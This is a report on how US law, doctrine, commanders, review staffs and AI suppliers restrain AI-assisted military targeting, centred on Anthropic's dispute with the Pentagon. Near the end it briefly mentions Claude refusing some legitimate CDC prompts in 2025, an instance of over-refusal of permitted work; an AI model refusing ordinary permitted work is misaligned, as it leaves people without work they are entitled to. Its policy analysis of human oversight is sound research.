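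Clark's point suggests what rules for support software might require, such as a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's decision, or a log of how often staff reject recommendations. The House text leaves the guidelines to the Pentagon, which could satisfy it by adding a paragraph on appropriate judgement to a revised directive. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports legislation but worries that officials will be slow to loosen controls as the software improves. His concern would be justified if the guidelines set a fixed review time. A requirement to measure how many errors reviewers catch would not need rewriting as the software improves, because the results would reflect changes in both the software and the reviewers.

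Neither version was law at the start of December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* describes the bill as in final negotiations, with party leaders reportedly considering attaching it to a government funding bill. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's prospects uncertain and lists the dispute over total defence spending first among the obstacles. The autonomy provisions are not the parties' main disagreement. Republicans on the Senate committee accepted much of their text from a Democratic bill, and the next Congress could take up the provisions again if this one runs out of time.

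### Rules between states

International rules on this boundary are even weaker. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, and since 2017 in a formal group of government experts. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a text. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted about 30 countries that want a ban. The United States doesn't support one, and argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

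In June 2026, after twelve years of talks, the group was still working from its chair's draft. If states adopted the draft, headquarters software that launched missiles without human approval would count as part of an autonomous weapon, a point the American directive leaves open to interpretation. Software that only makes recommendations would still not count, however quickly people approved them.

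The political declaration on military AI that the US State Department launched in 2023 covers support software but is not legally binding. NATO's targeting procedure has more practical force because it specifies the checks each target must pass before an attack. The procedure is hard to abolish quickly because the alliance decides by consensus, but an ally fighting outside NATO operations can follow its own.

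### Who can change each rule, and who would know

These rules differ most in how easily someone could remove them without being noticed.

| Rule | Who can change or suspend it | How fast | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence acts | Congress and the president | Usually a year or more | Everyone |
| The text of Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department, or the president by order | 90 days, on the 2026 order | Defence committees within 30 days; the public if the department publishes it |
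| Senior review of one weapon | The deputy secretary, by waiver | As fast as officials can sign | Defence committees within 30 days |
| A weapon's status as exempt | The organisation buying it | During development | Officials with access to its files |
| Joint targeting doctrine | The Pentagon | 19 months between the last two editions | Military staff; the public only through leaks or requests for records |
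| The responsible AI tenets | Project teams, by not following them | At once | Auditors, if they ask |
| Review time per target | Commanders | At once | The people in the room |

The rules on whether a weapon may act without approval are hard to change. The rules on how carefully a person must review a target before approving it are at the bottom of the table, and they can be changed without a signature or a report to any committee. Such changes go unreported mainly because no rule requires an armed force to record how long its staff spend on each target or how many recommendations they reject, rather than because of secrecy. A commander could halve review time without having to hide anything.

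The upper rows also have a weakness, because Congress can react to a waiver only after the weapon is in use. Withdrawing the weapon during a war would mean overruling a commander who says it saves soldiers' lives. Notification works best when the change is gradual or the country is at peace, but the deputy secretary's power to waive exists for sudden changes in wartime. Even so, a waiver has an author, a stated reason and an expected end, so Congress would at least know what to ask for if it wanted to restore the approval step.

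## Commanders, review staffs and suppliers as a restraint

The written rules let commanders decide how carefully people review a target, so much depends on the people involved. Commanders may want to keep the approval step because they answer for the strikes. Lawyers, testers and civilian-harm specialists can object to an attack or a weapon, and suppliers can refuse to sell software for certain uses. In the United States, a new defence secretary, a war or a contract dispute put pressure on each of these groups in 2025 and 2026.

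### Answering for a strike

Under the law of war, commanders are responsible for the attacks they order, whatever technology found the target. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also require them to prevent breaches of the law by their subordinates. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew or should have known of it and did nothing feasible to stop it.

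People who will answer for a weapon's mistakes have a motive to keep approval in human hands, because they want to be able to predict and stop those mistakes. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the biggest concerns about autonomous systems are "with the predictability and control over a capability that you put into operation". Because this motive comes from the law of war, it would remain if Directive 3000.09 were loosened.

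Legal responsibility is a weaker motive for approving each target than it looks, because it doesn't depend on that approval. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for the decision to launch it. The law also judges commanders by what was reasonable at the time. After a mistaken strike, Corn said, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, "and by extension any AI system". The better the software's record, the easier it is to show that relying on it was reasonable. If 99 of its last 100 targets were correct, an officer who took 20 seconds to approve a wrong one has a plausible defence, unless something on the screen should have raised a doubt. Legal responsibility therefore gives commanders more reason to check the software's record than to check each target.

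Senior commanders can't check each target. Erik Kurilla, Admiral Cooper's predecessor at US Central Command, said his staff built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. At that rate, he would have had at most 86 seconds to approve each target himself, even without sleeping. He had to delegate to officers, who then had to answer for targets that other people and software had prepared.

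An article published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes an officer deciding whether to act on a targeting recommendation. The recommendation arrives at 02:47 from an allied country's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell has spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life, but the officer has never met anyone in it. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30. With no written procedure to follow, the officer has to ask the adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The author presents this as a single operational moment, does not name the operation, and claims to have "been in the room". The article argues that, in practice, Australian commanders working with allies follow whatever standard the ally built into the software, while they answer to Australian law.

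Critics worry that in such a case, assigning responsibility only gives people someone to blame. The Pentagon's wording lends this some support. An official told Lyngaas that it is up to "the human operator and the chain of command" to use AI lawfully, naming the operator first although commanders and buyers choose the software, the staffing and the pace.

But the worry assumes that someone does get blamed, and there is little sign of that in the war with Iran. Cooper said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions", according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Some of those reports may be wrong or concern other forces, but if even a tenth are right, most of the officers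 involved have faced no inquiry. Responsibility can make officers careful only if they expect their mistakes to be investigated.

Commanders exercise their responsibility better when they turn it into a procedure. An article in The Cove proposes that the operator state the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander repeat each one before authorising the strike. Above a set level of expected civilian harm, a second officer would also have to agree. After each strike, the unit would record which model it used and what people had verified. The article offers these steps as drafts for units to try and reports no trial results.

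### What officers, officials and the public will accept

Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." His statement describes current practice but does not promise that it will continue, and it would also be true if an officer approved fifty targets with one click.

Some officers draw on their own experience to argue for human judgement. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He told his commander at once that it had been his decision.

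Ramos concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians and a child crouching by a road could be playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His own story supports only part of this. He had several sources that agreed, and he was ready to take responsibility, but he still made the wrong decision. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, which is an argument for decision support. His sense of responsibility did lead him to report the mistake immediately and honestly, and a force needs such reports to learn from its mistakes.

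A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the dispute over the company's limits, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They may have objected mainly to how the Pentagon treated a supplier, so the brief is weak evidence of what they think about autonomous weapons.

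The best recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers the public. In January 2026 the research company Ipsos polled 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
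|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

People preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones, and their support fell as the software did more by itself. The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in all nine countries. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions objected mainly to that use, and their principle had much less bearing on their views of the other five.

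Opinion on the other uses depended most on whether people thought AI was good for society, and then on how willing they were to see their country use force. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest some of them may see military AI as strategically necessary.

Public opinion therefore opposes removing the approval step, which is also where the American directive applies pressure, but accepts software that finds targets and suggests attacks. The survey didn't ask how long a person should spend on each suggested attack. Ipsos asked these questions before the war with Iran and left Ukraine, Russia and Israel out of the sample, so the results can't show whether people whose country is losing soldiers would still object to the autonomous system.

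Comparable surveys of officers would give a better idea of who is likely to resist a change in practice. The nearest evidence is the experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who approved strikes less readily when software had supplied the information. Their reluctance concerned recommendations. An officer who distrusts those would presumably trust an attack that no human had approved even less, but the participants were not asked about such attacks.

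### Lawyers, testers and civilian-harm staff

Commanders rely on specialists to tell them when an attack would be unlawful or a system unreliable. These specialists restrain commanders only if there are enough of them and they have time and information.

Lawyers advise commanders during attacks. An article in The Cove proposes five questions for the legal adviser to put to the commander. The first is whether the target is lawful on the evidence "independent of the AI". Another is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. In the article's scenario, the adviser has 30 seconds for all five, so the script would only work if staff had prepared most of the answers earlier.

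More lawyers would allow more time to review each target. One lawyer needs a little over eight hours to review 1,000 targets at 30 seconds each. At five minutes each, the review takes 83 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for seven lawyers. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that the need for legal experts will grow at every stage from buying a weapon to firing it.

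Other lawyers carry out weapons legal reviews, normally when a state buys the weapon. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits its forces to such reviews, but The Cove points out that the software behind a decision support system can change after the review. It proposes a new review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. Without one, a force could replace the language model in a targeting platform while the missiles, the screen and the legal approval stayed the same.

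The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that cloud companies and the Pentagon's own staff test a new version of Claude before the Pentagon puts it to operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. These tests measure the model's performance, but they wouldn't reveal whether a tired analyst notices when the model is wrong. The Pentagon's independent test office could run that kind of trial, but the administration has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

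The civilian-harm specialists have had the deepest cuts. The Pentagon set up its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2023 to help commands avoid killing civilians and learn from cases where they had. The Intercept obtained the centre's annual report for 2025, which the Pentagon had promised to publish but hadn't posted by July 2026. The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and was on course to be fully operational by the end of that year, but by then it had only seven civilians and two members of the military. Two defence officials said in July 2026 that the number hadn't changed.

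The cuts went beyond the centre. Cooper said the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon also stopped work on a database for tracking civilian harm. In May its inspector general described the protection effort as largely "inactive". Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab.

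The same annual report describes an AI assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. If every task sped up that much, nine people could do the work of 300. But the assistant analyses where civilians are before an attack, and doesn't interview survivors or examine wreckage afterwards. The 97 per cent figure also measures only speed. A defence official said a related tool, built on the Maven Smart System, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That is plausible, since staff who can map hospitals and schools quickly will map more of them, but staff still have to notice when a map is out of date.

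Congress requires the Pentagon to do civilian-harm work, which seems to have kept the centre open but not staffed. Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's civilian-harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, thinks Hegseth's team kept "a thread of the program" so it could claim to follow the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but a current official agreed with his description. Nine lawmakers joined Senator Elizabeth Warren in telling Hegseth that the cuts may break the law.

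### The clause that Anthropic wouldn't drop

Suppliers can restrain an armed force through their terms of sale. Anthropic's terms for defence users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude.

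The limits didn't affect targeting support. According to Lyngaas's sources, Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for American commanders in the war with Iran. The clause would have applied only if the Pentagon had wanted Claude to select and attack targets on its own, so it restricted the move from support to autonomous engagement.

The Pentagon had worked under the clause since it began using Claude, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a department-wide platform, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

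Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. The company also argued that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, and on 27 February Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business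 with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the talks, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during operations. He also objected that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a crew defending a ship has only seconds to act and no commander would accept having to call a software company in that time.

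The record supports Michael's other fears less well. The Pentagon offered no evidence against Anthropic's account that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the government has installed it. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

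### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not given it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns "an adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

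The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority read this to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a news story reposted on Formosa Deportiva's page *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

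The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in defence work, though other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

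The majority's reading could affect other suppliers more than it affects Anthropic. Most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. If such training can count as manipulation, a company that wants defence contracts has a reason to leave out military refusals. In its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". This is probably an overstatement, since the Pentagon must still find a significant risk and show that no milder measure would work. The judges did have one small example of refusals causing trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

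A court win for Anthropic wouldn't restore its limits on how the Pentagon uses AI. The courts are deciding whether the government may punish a company for refusing. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic doesn't dispute that. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains autonomous weapons only until the Pentagon has another supplier that doesn't refuse.

### Should a supplier have a say?

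Critics of Anthropic object that a private company shouldn't set military policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a chief executive's view of war. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". If one company can forbid autonomous weapons, another could forbid arms for Taiwan, a restriction that Anthropic's supporters might dislike.

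Amodei accepts much of this. He has said that the military makes operational decisions, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that his exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". His defenders can add that companies often turn down business, and that a manufacturer gives the customer useful information when it warns that its product isn't fit for a purpose.

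Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the restriction. The first is that Claude is too unreliable to attack without a person. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own product, the Pentagon can test the claim, and this reason would no longer apply once a later model passed. The democratic objection is much stronger against the second reason, which concerns the company's values and would still hold for a perfect model. But a company that acts on its values by declining to sell doesn't set policy for anyone else as long as the buyer has alternatives.

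In early 2026 the Pentagon had poor alternatives to Anthropic. According to CSIS, Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that nobody could simply switch on other models in classified systems. This dependence, which the Pentagon had created itself, gave Anthropic some power over the military. Such power lasts about as long as it takes to replace the supplier, and on 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

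### The terms that other companies accepted

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) noted that the Pentagon had given almost no details of the contracts except that they covered all "lawful operational use". Some of the eight mainly provide computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, so fewer than eight were replacements for Claude.

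As Warren points out, no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. An agreement that allows every lawful use therefore leaves the matter to Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. Some of the contracts may be stricter. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, reached in late February, included a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the work, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right without the contract text.

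Warren asked for the full text, and asked whether the terms differ between companies and whether any company got narrower language than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. The last question matters most for judging suppliers as a restraint. If another company kept a limit on autonomous weapons in different words, the Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic, and suppliers can keep limits by negotiating quietly. If none did, the industry gave up the restriction within about two months.

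Google's history suggests that limits of this kind don't last even inside a company. Palantir replaced Google on Project Maven after the employee protests of 2018, and by May 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling above $1 billion. A year later Google joined the companies supplying classified networks. Some employees still object. In March 2026, staff from Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity, but neither company changed course.

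### Which restraints have survived

Officials say that people approved every strike in the war with Iran, and no evidence has emerged that they didn't. But commanders had little reason to drop approval, since they could strike more than 1,000 targets in a day with it in place. Ukraine may be a harder test of whether commanders keep approval, because jamming there cuts the link to the person who approves. If the account of drones flying in "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar is true, being answerable for their actions didn't stop commanders from releasing drones that killed whatever they found, though it may have influenced where they sent them.

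War also made the courts more cautious. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Suppliers that resist can therefore expect less help from judges in wartime, when their refusal would matter most.

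The change of leadership in 2025 damaged the review staffs more than the war did. The civilian-protection centre lost most of its people before the first strike on Iran, so the pressure of fighting can't explain the losses. The new leadership left the approval step intact, since it costs almost nothing to keep and lets Hegseth assure senators that humans decide. Review staff, who can delay a strike or document a mistake, cost money and can embarrass the people who employ them.

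Of the cases here, only Anthropic's restraint held through a commercial loss. The company kept its two limits but lost its Pentagon work and, by its own estimate, billions of dollars in business. Its competitors signed within weeks or months, so its policy stopped restraining the Pentagon. The policy might have had more effect if several suppliers had refused together, because the department would then have had to choose between accepting the limits and having no advanced model on its classified networks.
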